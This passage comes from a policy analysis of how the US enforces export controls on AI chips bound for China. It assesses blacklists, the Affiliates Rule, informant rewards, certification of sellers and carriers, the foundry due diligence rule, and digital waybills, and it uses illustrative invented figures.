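BIS tried to solve this with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. It extended the restrictions to every foreign company that was at least 50 percent owned, directly or through other firms, by one or more listed companies. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a Malaysian firm and another owned 25 percent, exports to the Malaysian firm needed a licence, as if it were on the list itself. The Treasury has long used the same test for financial sanctions. According to The Wire China,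 the rule added more than 20,000 companies.

Under the Affiliates Rule, sellers could no longer just compare a customer's name with the list, because most of the companies covered did not appear on it. They also had to find out who owned the customer, and BIS could penalise them even for an honest mistake. If a seller knew that a listed company held a stake in the customer but could not establish its size, the seller had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or qualify for an exception. A large minority stake was a warning sign that called for further checks. In these cases the rule worked much like a preventive control, because the sale had to wait until the seller resolved the doubt.

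The 50 percent test was in force for about six weeks. After trade talks with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, so in December 2026 the older, narrower standard applies. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the test will return in January.

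DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two governments. In a matching concession, Beijing extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, also from 10 November, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). In CyberScoop that spring, Burnham had urged the administration not to trade away prosecutions in its talks with Beijing, but the Affiliates Rule was by then already part of the bargaining. A distributor that takes an order in December for delivery in February does not know which ownership test will apply.

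The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for AI chips than for most other goods, because subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence for advanced chips anyway. For these chips, the rule would mainly extend the licence requirement to firms, such as some joint ventures, that have no Chinese parent but in which blacklisted companies together hold half the shares.

Neither control works when the ownership records are false. CNAS, citing the news site The Information, describes how a company in eastern China used such records to hide its identity when it placed the $120 million order for H100s. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company with a local website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to fool any NVIDIA staff who came to inspect. The chips left for China some weeks later.

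### Delay and replacement

Blacklisting can also fail when officials identify the right company only after it has started buying chips. The following example uses invented numbers.

A front company buys 200 servers a month, each with eight chips, and sends them all to China. Investigators detect it after six months, and BIS lists it three months later. By then it has bought 14,400 chips. The people behind it need one month to start buying through a successor, which also lasts nine months. The network therefore trades for nine months in every ten. If

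- *q* is the number of chips it buys per month,
- *t* is the number of months from a front company's first purchase to its listing, and
- *g* is the gap in months before the next one starts,

then the network obtains on average 12 × *q* × *t* / (*t* + *g*) chips a year. With these numbers, that is 17,280 chips. Without any blacklist the network would have obtained 19,200, so all the work of detecting and listing its companies has cost it only 10 percent of its supply.

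The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chips per front company | Chips per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,400 | 17,280 | |
| Detection takes three months instead of six | 9,600 | 16,460 | 5% |
| Listing takes six weeks instead of three months | 12,000 | 16,940 | 2% |
| Replacement takes two months instead of one | 14,400 | 15,710 | 9% |
| Replacement takes six months instead of one | 14,400 | 11,520 | 33% |
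| Each front company buys 100 servers a month instead of 200 | 7,200 | 8,640 | 50% |

Halving the orders helps most, because it halves the flow in every month of trading. However, the network could respond by running two front companies at once, and smaller orders may take longer to attract attention. A blacklist cannot limit how much an unlisted company buys, so sellers would have to do that.

Delaying the replacement of blacklisted front companies is the most useful change that enforcement itself can make. One extra month between front companies blocks about 1,570 chips a year, while detecting each company a month sooner blocks only about 210. With a single company, faster detection blocks 4,800 chips, but most of that gain disappears if a successor starts buying a month later. If the network has the successor ready in advance, it gets 19,200 chips a year however quickly BIS acts, and faster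 detection only forces it to set up companies more often.

The gap may be longer than the example assumes. At the CSIS price of $40,000 per chip, the front company's 1,600 chips a month cost $64 million. In its simulation, CNAS assumed that sellers in the small-lot trade each handle between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, and that only real cloud companies acting as fronts order between 10,000 and 100,000 a year. The company in the example orders on the scale of those cloud companies. A successor would probably need a data centre and a business history that satisfied a server maker, and it could hardly acquire these in a month unless someone had started much earlier. Small shell companies are easier to replace, but each buys less.

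Officials can delay a listed company's successor by listing the address as well, for example when several listed companies share it. Under BIS's Entity List rules, every firm that uses the address then needs a licence, including firms that BIS has never heard of. This hampers a network that registers one company after another at the same office, though the network can rent a different one. Arresting the organisers should delay a successor for longer, since they have the contacts and the money, but many live where American police cannot reach them.

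### The agency behind the list

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the agency's enforcement budget was $122 million for fiscal year 2026. That pays for 299 positions, 25 of them abroad. These staff enforce the rules on all American exports, from AI chips to aircraft parts. Kessler said they had more cases and leads than they could handle.

The overseas posts matter most for chips, because much of the route lies outside the United States. In June 2025 CNAS counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. It also cited a report that BIS had two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. A small staff lengthens both delays in the example, because someone has to notice the front company and then gather facts that the committee will accept.

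BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, according to GAO. For fiscal year 2026, BIS requested $303 million and 830 positions (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025) but received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. It has requested $450 million for 2027, including $301 million for enforcement, which would have 669 positions, with 65 officials abroad.

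Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). His claim has some support, since BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a few large settlements can account for most of a year's total, so another hundred agents would not necessarily increase fines in proportion. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time, which makes it hard to judge whether 669 is the right number.

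### What blacklists do well

A blacklist may be worth having even if a network can evade it, because it puts little burden on the government, sellers or legitimate buyers. BIS has to investigate only the companies it suspects. Sellers can check a name in minutes, and a hospital or university that is not on the list can buy servers without having to prove anything. Critics of wider controls see this light burden as the main reason to rely on lists.

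Listing is also a much heavier penalty for an established business than for a shell company. A cloud provider with customers, staff and a data centre cannot simply change its name and start again, so its replacement time, in the terms of the example, is very long. Depending on how it is listed, it may also lose access to ordinary American goods. The threat of listing should therefore influence the larger companies on the route, including some that might otherwise be tempted to resell a few hundred servers.

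Fines also give sellers a reason to spend money on checking their customers. Kessler testified that in the previous year BIS had announced penalties of $252 million against Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and $95 million against Cadence over design software. A Bosch case brought another $36 million because microelectronics and software had reached a company on the Entity List.

None of those three cases concerned AI chips, however, and all three companies had the money to pay. A fine does little to deter people who organise a shell company with an empty bank account. The threat of prison deters them more, but only if American authorities can catch them, and so far they have caught Hsu but not Shao.

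Smugglers got the large manufacturers' chips through distributors and resellers who asked few questions. BIS can fine these sellers without proving that they knew of a violation, but CNAS wrote in 2025 that it was reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024, staff of a Senate subcommittee had recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations when they fail to investigate clear warning signs. The larger penalties since then suggest that BIS has become more willing to punish companies. If it did the same with chip resellers, fewer of them would be willing to sell to a new front company, so replacing a blacklisted one would take longer.

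### Paying informants and sharing intelligence

The people who relabel boxes, book freight or set up dummy servers for a smuggling scheme know about it long before BIS does, and any of them could report it. BIS already offers rewards for some reports of sanctions violations, but CNAS considers them too small to make much difference. It supports a bipartisan Senate bill of April 2025 that would create a reward programme like the one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

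The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. CNAS says that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each, and that the programme has helped bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. The Senate bill would fund rewards for export informants from export fines. CNAS proposes opening the export programme to foreigners as well, because most violations probably happen abroad, and limiting it to violations of at least $1 million so that minor reports do not overwhelm BIS.

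Rewards for informants would probably work best against companies that can pay a penalty. An informant who received 10 to 30 percent of a $250 million penalty against a server maker would get $25 million to $75 million, which is enough to risk a career for. A report about an insolvent shell company may bring nothing, because there is no penalty to share. American law also gives a warehouse worker in Malaysia little protection from his employer. CNAS suggests letting informants report anonymously through a lawyer and, in some cases, giving them American visas.

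The example suggests that a report will stop few chips from being smuggled if it leads only to an earlier listing. A report is worth much more if it identifies the people and money behind the front company, because investigators can then also pursue the company that replaces it. That would take time, and BIS already has more leads than it can follow. CNAS also wants reports reviewed quickly, since long waits have weakened other whistleblower programmes.

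CNAS's proposal for private lawsuits would relieve the government of some of the work. Under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, private citizens can sue on its behalf and keep part of what they recover. Such suits made up about 70 percent of cases under the act in fiscal year 2022 and brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered. CNAS would allow the same for export violations, and the Justice Department could take over a case or leave it to the citizen. But fraud against the government usually involves a contractor that American courts can reach. A judgment against a dissolved company in Malaysia would be worth very little, so these suits, too, would mainly pressure manufacturers and large distributors.

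Intelligence agencies could help where informants and lawsuits are least likely to succeed. They can follow payments and communications across borders and may discover who controls a company when the public register lists a false name. According to CNAS, BIS has a unit that receives intelligence, but it mainly supports decisions on licence applications. Few people apply for licences to send banned chips to China, and smugglers do not apply at all. CNAS proposes a joint team of BIS investigators and intelligence analysts to map smuggling networks and warn of shipments before they leave.

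If such a team could recognise a successor company as soon as someone registered it, the team would directly counter the replacement of blacklisted firms. BIS would still have to turn secret information into something sellers can act on. Publishing a listing may reveal how the agencies learned of the company. A private warning to the few server makers able to fill a large order reveals less and takes effect sooner. But there are too many smaller resellers for BIS to warn this way, and a front company that no agency has noticed can still buy from any of them.

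## Certifying sellers and distributors in advance

A front company that no agency has noticed still has to find a seller. If only approved sellers could handle AI chips, and all of them knew how to recognise a false customer, the front company's first order might be refused. Harithas proposed such a certification scheme in 2024. BIS already runs a related system for the firms that design and package chips, and its history gives some idea of how advance approval works in practice.

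### The course, the test and the list

Under the CSIS scheme, distributors, resellers and logistics providers could deal in controlled chips only after passing a government course. Authorised server makers would attend it too. BIS specialists and customs officials from the partner country would teach the course together. They would explain the American rules, smugglers' current methods, and how to recognise and report a front company. Participants would also practise filling in digital waybills and get help connecting the waybills to their sales software. Firms that could not attend in person would watch recordings and join live question sessions.

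At the end, an official from BIS or the host country would set a test with multiple-choice questions, waybill exercises and imaginary sales. A firm would need the resulting certificate to join the list of approved sellers. Harithas wants refresher workshops at least once a year, because the rules and the smugglers' methods change. A seller could lose its certificate if an audit or spot check showed that it had neglected its customer checks.

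Harithas also drafted nine warning signs for the course. A seller should look more closely if a customer:

- resembles an entry on a government watchlist in its name, address or affiliates
- orders chips that do not suit its business, such as advanced processors for a steel mill
- wants to pay cash for a large order when ordinary credit is available
- turns down installation or training
- has no clear business history or online presence
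- knows little about the chip but insists on buying it
- gives vague delivery dates or an unusual destination
- proposes a roundabout route
- asks for packaging that does not suit the goods or the means of transport.

A seller would have to check the Entity List and the government's other lists of parties for the first sign. Harithas names the Commerce Control List, which is a list of goods.

The signs would expose careless smugglers but would be less effective against a shell company as well prepared as the one behind the $120 million order for H100s. A seller who checked that company against the list might have found nothing wrong.

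A more serious gap is that the scheme has no real check on sellers. Harithas wants background checks and financial audits for logistics providers. He writes that chip sellers would also be "thoroughly screened", but the only conditions he sets for them are the workshop and the test. A smuggler who had set up a reselling business could take the test like anyone else, and would leave knowing exactly what honest sellers look for. To keep such people out, BIS would also have to examine each applicant's owners, finances and past sales.

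### Careless sellers and complicit ones

The course makes more sense for the small, inexperienced resellers Harithas wants to train rather than exclude. If he is right that they break the rules by accident, a short course could prevent much diversion at little cost.

His evidence for this is thin. He relies on unnamed industry insiders and gives no figures for how many small resellers fail to check their customers, or why. The prosecutions so far mostly concern people accused of deliberate deception, but they don't settle the question, because prosecutors generally need to prove intent and so are unlikely to charge a seller who was merely careless.

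Training would also solve only part of the problem he describes, because a reseller that has learned to ask who owns its customer still needs a way to find out. BIS would have to give certified sellers cheap access to screening tools or let them refer difficult cases to someone who has those tools.

It can be hard to tell whether a seller is unable to check buyers or unwilling to. A reseller may lose its largest order of the year by asking awkward questions, and if it doesn't ask, it can later plead inexperience. Certification would weaken that excuse. The legal definition of knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller who had passed a test on front companies would find it difficult to claim not to have recognized the signs.

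### How BIS vets chip designers and packagers

BIS introduced its own approval system after a customer deceived TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to a letter to BIS from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Huawei had been under a strict American export ban since 2020. In October 2024, researchers at the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made part inside Huawei's AI processors.

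A foundry can easily miss such a deception. According to BIS, contracts may forbid the foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and the file may not reveal how powerful the finished chip will be. A customer can also order small dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and have another company package several as one powerful chip.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 therefore starts from suspicion. A foundry or packager must presume that any logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre technology, or anything more advanced, is a controlled AI chip. This covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI. The original rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

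- The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packager attests to the same limit.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

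BIS chose to count transistors because a foundry can estimate their number without trusting the customer. The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the maximum transistor density of its process. For example, a hypothetical die of 250 square millimetres with 100 million transistors per square millimetre has 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two such dies in one package have 50 billion, which is well over it, so the rule depends on who does the packaging.

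A designer or packager that wants approved status sends BIS a request stating who it is, who owns it and how it will keep records, and certifying that it will follow the rules. The End-User Review Committee, which also decides who goes on the Entity List, considers the applicant's compliance record, ability to prevent diversion, business relationships and home country's export controls. The committee can ask for a site visit before deciding. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country cannot apply, because BIS believes they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

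An approved firm must promptly report any important change in the information it gave BIS, and BIS can suspend or revoke the firm's status in whole or in part. A firm that is refused faces no new licence requirement as a result, so an honest firm loses little by applying. The agencies drew up the first lists themselves, naming 33 designers, including NVIDIA and Apple, and 24 packagers, including TSMC and Samsung.

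Approval lets the foundry accept the designer's own statement of an AI chip's performance, but it does not free the chip from export controls. NVIDIA's most powerful chips still need a licence for China, even though TSMC can rely on what NVIDIA says about their performance.

Authorised status is a temporary substitute for approval. Designers are eligible if they have headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent in an embargoed country, and let the foundry report on them. The foundry fills in a vetting form that asks, for example, whether the designer appears to be a genuine business, whether anyone in the deal is on a watchlist, and whether a freight forwarder is named as the final destination. If the foundry cannot resolve a worrying answer, it must investigate further before going ahead. Every quarter it sends BIS the form and reports the models and quantities it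 has sold to that designer.

The temporary arrangement was due to tighten in April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After that, a designer will count as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers. If the committee takes longer than 180 days to decide on an application, an honest designer could lose its status while waiting.

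This system examines a firm's ownership and record, which the CSIS course would not do. It is also easier to run than a scheme for resellers, because very few foundries can make advanced chips and BIS can collect its reports from them. Resellers are far more numerous, and many of them could close and reopen under another name. But in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Harithas doubted whether BIS had the capacity to enforce the foundry rule along with the wider AI Diffusion Rule.

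Little public evidence shows how much diversion the rule has prevented. The committee chairman wrote in August 2026 that, to his knowledge, foundries including TSMC had followed it. He also asked BIS whether it had found any diversion by firms that had not followed it. No second case like Sophgo's has become public, but it took an outside laboratory to discover the first one.

### Fewer routes since November 2026

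For more than a year it was unclear whether the foundry rule still applied. The rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement introduced by the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The committee chairman warned that a foundry could conclude it no longer had to check its customers. In November 2026 BIS kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome.

The change affects designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in China, Russia, other countries of concern, or one of the five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. According to the Korean trade press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), foundries can no longer clear these designers' chips by transistor count, whoever does the counting, and can clear them only on the basis of approved or authorised status.

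| Designer | What overcame the presumption before | What overcomes it now |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised | The designer's status | The designer's status |
| Neither, based outside the affected countries | A transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager | The same |
| Neither, based in one of the five diversion-risk countries | A transistor count | Nothing, until it gains approval |
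| Neither, with a Chinese parent | A transistor count | Nothing, and it cannot gain approval |

Lin and Harithas had advised Chinese designers to use approved packagers outside China, but the new rule removes that option. A designer in Singapore can still apply for approval, but it cannot use authorised status while it waits, because none of the five countries is among the partners whose companies qualify.

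A Chinese-funded company in Southeast Asia could split an AI chip into parts that each stayed below the limit, then have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. An accurate count would not reveal this, since each part would be small. For these designers, BIS therefore now relies on an assessment of the company instead of a measurement of the chip.

That makes the system more preventive and more dependent on the committee's judgement. A start-up in Malaysia with a harmless 20-billion-transistor chip could previously have shown that the chip was harmless through an approved packager. It must now persuade officials in Washington that the company itself is trustworthy, though it may have little history to show. 이 reports that the lost routes mattered most to small designers, and that Korean packagers, which hold six of the 24 approved places, may lose business.

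### Chipmakers' own partner programmes

Chipmakers already decide which companies may sell their products. Harithas counted five distributors, three server makers and ten resellers among NVIDIA's official sellers in Japan, where NVIDIA has its largest sales presence in the Asia-Pacific region. BIS could train these 18 companies quickly, but chips can pass from them to smaller resellers that NVIDIA has never approved.

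A chipmaker has some advantages over a government in choosing sellers. It sees orders as they arrive, can tell when a partner suddenly doubles its purchases, and can stop supplying a customer without publishing a rule or proving anything.

However, a chipmaker chooses partners mainly to sell chips, and it loses revenue when it drops a good customer. NVIDIA cut off Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its sales records. NVIDIA's decision binds only NVIDIA and the partners that follow it, so a rejected customer can try another brand or an independent reseller. Government certification would bind every seller. BIS could publish its criteria, use intelligence that no company has, and penalise applicants that lie.

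The two kinds of approval would work best together. If chipmakers had to sell only to certified distributors, and certified distributors only to certified resellers, an uncertified reseller would struggle to get chips. BIS could then compare what each reseller reported with the chipmaker's sales records.

### Screening 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 sellers apply for certification and 20 of them are complicit in smuggling. BIS checks every applicant's owners and records, and catches 80 percent of the complicit sellers but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the honest ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how many chip sellers are complicit or how many of them a check would find.

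| | Complicit | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Certified | 4 | 931 | 935 |

The share of complicit sellers falls from 2 percent among applicants to about 0.4 percent on the approved list. But three quarters of the refused firms are honest. Many of them would probably be small or new businesses with little track record, the firms Harithas wanted to help. They would need a way to appeal, and BIS could not treat a refusal as evidence of guilt.

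The effect on smuggling depends on how many chips the remaining four sellers can move. If each of the original 20 diverted 500 chips a year, the total was 10,000. If the four continue at the same rate, it falls to 2,000. However, smugglers who can no longer use the other 16 have a strong incentive to take their orders to the four. If each of the four then diverts 2,500 chips a year, the total is back at 10,000, and certification has refused 49 honest firms without reducing smuggling. Each seller would need to move about 210 chips a month, well within the range of 17 to 1,000 that CNAS assumed for the small-lot trade.

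Certification could make such growth easier. A server maker may give a certified reseller larger orders and ask it fewer questions, and a customs officer may be less inclined to open its boxes. Four certified bad sellers may therefore do more harm than 16 uncertified ones, because the four would have a government's assurance that they were safe to deal with, which none of the 20 had before.

If the check catches a share *d* of the complicit sellers, each one who passes must divert 1 / (1 − *d*) times as much as before to replace what the others would have diverted. That is twice as much when *d* is 50 percent, five times when it is 80 percent, and 20 times when it is 95 percent. A better check therefore lets fewer complicit sellers pass and leaves each of them more volume to replace. BIS could also cap the number of chips that a newly certified seller may handle until an audit has confirmed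 where the chips went. With a cap of 600 a year, the four sellers could together divert at most 2,400 a year.

Repeated applications are another weakness. If the 16 refused sellers reapply under new names and have the same chance of passing, about three more will pass. After three rounds, roughly ten of the original 20 will have a certificate. To prevent this, BIS would have to identify the people behind each application or require firms to have traded genuinely for several years before applying.

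Yearly renewal would help only if BIS examined new evidence. If it repeated the original check, it would wrongly refuse another 47 or so honest firms and would probably accept the same false papers again. A review of the year's actual sales would be more likely to find the four dishonest firms.

### A corrupt insider at an approved firm

The main objection to certification is that it cannot stop someone at an approved firm who knows the rules and chooses to break them. Supermicro would surely have qualified as an approved seller, but prosecutors accuse one of its founders, who would not have needed a workshop to learn the rules, and others of diverting its servers.

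Harithas accepts part of this. He aimed the course at unintentional violators and expected determined smugglers to get around it. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says* reports that he thought enforcement should be a matter of "defining the level of failure that is acceptable". That is reasonable for small resellers who occasionally lose a box of chips, but less convincing if a few large insiders account for most of the diverted chips, as the sums in the known cases suggest they might.

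Audits are the most obvious remedy, but BIS could carry out only a few. If it audited 50 of the 935 certified sellers at random each year, it would have only about a one in five chance each year of picking any of the four complicit ones. It would do better to start with the largest sellers and those whose sales had grown fastest, since a complicit seller has to sell more to make up for those that BIS refused to certify. Auditors would also need evidence from outside the firm, because an insider can prepare the files. In the Supermicro-linked case, the accused allegedly prepared dummy servers as well.

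Personal liability may deter an insider more than the risk of an audit does. BIS could require a named executive to sign a statement about each large sale, so that a lie would itself be an offence. It already asks for such statements in some cases. For example, the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the exporter to certify that the recipient has demonstrated sufficient security procedures. The policy also calls for an independent US laboratory to test the chip's performance, so BIS does not have to take the exporter's word for it. A signature would not stop someone who expects never to be caught, but it would make colleagues more reluctant to approve a sale they doubted.

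Losing certification would be a severe penalty for a large server maker, so its owners would have good reason to watch their executives. But BIS might hesitate to impose it, because thousands of lawful customers could depend on the company and most of its staff would have done nothing wrong. The foundry rule lets BIS revoke a firm's status in part, and a similar power might help here. BIS could, for example, suspend one regional office or bar the firm from selling to new customers during an investigation. A small reseller has much less to lose, and its owner could apply again through another company.

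BIS could also make sellers investigate more thoroughly before each sale. A seller must already investigate any warning sign it notices, and ask BIS for advice or a licence if it cannot resolve the doubt. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that the foundry rule's customer checks add to these duties. In November 2026 BIS added that, to comply with the new data-centre control, chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. These duties make it harder for an honest employee to overlook a front company, but they do little against an executive who can overrule that employee, unless the employee can report the sale to someone outside the firm.

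An insider has a harder time cheating when another company holds a record he cannot change. When a foundry or an approved packager counts the transistors under the foundry rule, a dishonest designer would have to corrupt that company too. The rule lacks this protection for approved designers because it accepts their own statements. Similarly, a server seller's report that a machine went to Singapore is unconfirmed unless the company that carried it there separately reports the delivery.

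## Prescreening shippers and tracing consignments

The other half of the CSIS scheme relies on delivery reports from carriers. Harithas wants only preapproved logistics providers to carry AI chips, and wants them to report missing consignments to BIS. BIS could then compare what a seller claims to have sold with what a separate company has moved.

### From the sale to the spot check

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 20 AI servers. It must name an approved logistics provider when it places the order, and it can use only an approved route. If it names no provider, the seller must cancel the sale. BIS can therefore use the sales record to find out which carrier should have the goods.

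The seller issues a digital waybill through its ordinary sales software. The waybill has a QR code or similar tag unique to the consignment, and a digital check that the document is genuine. It lists the goods' type, quantity, value, origin and destination, as well as the logistics provider and its approval status. Customs officers stamp or sign the waybill when they inspect the goods, so by the end of the journey it should carry a mark from every checkpoint.

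Once a month, the logistics provider reports to BIS any consignment "not received" within a set period of two to four weeks. BIS uses these reports to choose sellers for spot checks and identify buyers that may be front companies.

Harithas does not specify who has to receive the goods. He expects the reports to reveal mismatches between recorded sales and actual shipments, and to direct checks toward vendors. This suggests he means goods that the seller never handed to the carrier. His wording could also cover goods that the carrier collected but the buyer never got, and BIS would need to know about both.

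The period would also have to start when the servers are ready to leave, because a buyer may order them months in advance. With monthly reports, BIS would learn of a missing consignment between two and about six weeks after that date if the limit were two weeks, and between four and about eight weeks after it if the limit were four. Servers that travel by air could be running in China by then, so the reports are more useful for stopping the same buyer's next order than for recovering the first.

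A shorter limit gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. To use invented numbers, suppose carriers move 10,000 consignments a year and smugglers intercept 20 of them. If 3 percent of the honest consignments are still in transit after two weeks, a two-week limit gives BIS about 320 reports, and one in 16 concerns a real diversion. If only 0.5 percent are still in transit after four weeks, a four-week limit gives BIS about 70 reports, and two in seven concern real diversions. With 25 enforcement posts abroad, BIS could follow up 70 reports much more easily than 320.

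Someone would also have to build the database. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, told Congress in March 2024 that the agency relied on "antiquated systems fielded in the mid-2000s using 1990s technology", according to Export Compliance Daily.

### Matching sales with deliveries

The next table shows six invented consignments. For each one, a complete reconciliation compares how many servers the seller recorded, how many the carrier collected, and how many reached the declared buyer.

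| Waybill | Sold | Collected | Delivered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | The buyer installed the servers |
| B | 15 | 0 | 0 | The seller gave the servers to a different carrier |
| C | 30 | 30 | 0 | Someone rerouted the consignment to Hong Kong |
| D | 25 | 25 | 22 | Thieves took three servers on the way |
| E | 10 | 10 | 0 | Customs held the consignment for an extra week |
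| F | 40 | 40 | 40 | The buyer repacked the servers and sent them to China |
| Total | 140 | 125 | 82 | |

Of the 140 servers sold, 58 have not reached their buyers. Ten are only late, and thieves or smugglers have taken the other 48. BIS would find 15 of the 48 if it only compared sales with collections. Someone would also have to count the servers delivered in consignment D to find that three were stolen, because the rest of the consignment arrived.

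The records for consignment F match, although its 40 servers are in China. Reconciliation therefore finds 48 of the 88 lost servers in this example. Smugglers who knew how the system worked would stop diverting goods in transit and use the method behind consignment F instead, and BIS might then receive no reports of diverted goods.

In the Supermicro-linked case, whether delivery records would reveal the alleged diversion depends on whether it happened before or after delivery. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, the servers went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer in Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on. Engadget's *Three people have been charged with illegally exporting NVIDIA GPUs to China* also describes a logistics company that was paid to repackage servers,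 but places the work in Taiwan. If the firm repacked the servers after delivery, the sales and delivery records would agree, as they do for consignment F. If it repacked them in Taiwan and they never reached the declared buyer, an accurate delivery record would not match the sales record.

In the Hsu case, whether a waybill revealed the diversion would depend on where it ended. The Wire China reports that Hsu falsely told Lenovo, which supplied the chips, that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained one shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. Hsu then used warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly opened Lenovo's boxes and relabelled the chips. A waybill that ended at an American distribution centre would have recorded a successful delivery, but one that continued to the supposed customer in Thailand would have remained open, and BIS could have asked why nothing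 had arrived.

BIS should therefore require the waybill to follow the goods to the declared end user, including through domestic sales. It could also require a new waybill for every resale. This would record honest resales, but the buyer in consignment F would have no reason to issue a new waybill.

### Approval and its rewards

Harithas proposes eight criteria for choosing logistics providers:

- a five-year operating record, including any major incidents, policy breaches or violations
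- advanced technology for screening packages
- regular training for employees who handle controlled goods
- background checks on staff involved in shipping them
- financial audits, on the reasoning that a solvent company is less open to corruption
- a record of filling in and keeping shipping documents correctly
- secure routes, with direct ones preferred to transshipment
- a history of cooperation with customs and enforcement agencies in the region.

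The five-year record would keep out a freight company that smugglers had just registered. The CSIS proposal for certifying sellers has no similar barrier. But Harithas sets no thresholds for passing, so BIS would have to decide, for example, how many past violations are too many. The screening equipment is useful mainly against people who hide chips in other cargo. It does little when the sender openly declares a server but lies about who will use it.

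Large carriers would meet the criteria more easily. Harithas thinks they deserve more trust because they keep to fixed routes, share information with customs and have more to lose from a scandal. He considers small private couriers more open to bribes.

Approved providers would also have to pass the certification course. Yet CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reported in September 2026 that government-led training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose. BIS would have to reverse the slowdown before it could require every carrier in the trade to take the course.

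In return, Harithas proposes giving distributors and resellers a small share of the transaction fee on each waybill. Logistics providers that submitted to BIS audits would get faster customs treatment after the first year. Insurers might also charge less for consignments with a digital waybill, because these would be easier to trace and so less likely to be stolen.

The fee share is probably too small to matter to resellers. If BIS charged $100 per waybill and passed on 10 percent, a reseller would earn $10 on a server whose chips alone cost about $320,000. A lower insurance premium is more promising, since insurers would save money if fewer consignments disappeared.

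Faster customs treatment is worth more to a carrier, but it is also very useful to smugglers. Harithas himself notes that officials look less closely at well-known carriers. Cocaine traffickers exploit this by opening an honest company's container, adding their goods and fitting a duplicate seal, without the sender or recipient knowing. If approved carriers face fewer inspections, smugglers gain more from getting chips into those carriers' containers or bribing their staff. Customs services could reduce the risk by giving approved carriers shorter queues while still opening some of their consignments at random.

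### What trusted-trader programmes have shown

Customs services have offered companies a similar bargain for more than 20 years. The United States launched the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Members agree to meet security standards and face fewer inspections in return.

GAO reported in 2005 that customs officials were reducing scrutiny of members before verifying their security measures, and that the later checks were too weak to show that those measures worked. In 2008 it reported that the programme still had no measure of its effect on supply chain security. By 2017, data errors were preventing officials from showing whether members received the promised benefits.

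These findings concern how officials checked and rewarded members. They do not include how often smugglers used members' cargo, or whether they used it less than other companies' cargo, so they do not show whether approved carriers are safer. They do suggest that BIS should verify a carrier before relaxing inspections. BIS could also inspect a random sample of both approved and other cargo from the start, which would give it the comparison that the American programme lacked.

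Many other countries run authorised economic operator schemes, which give trusted companies simpler or faster customs procedures. The European Court of Auditors examined the European Union's scheme in 2023 and judged it solid but unevenly implemented. Uneven checks would be a serious problem for AI chip export controls if countries accepted one another's approvals, because a carrier could apply where the checks were weakest and use its status elsewhere.

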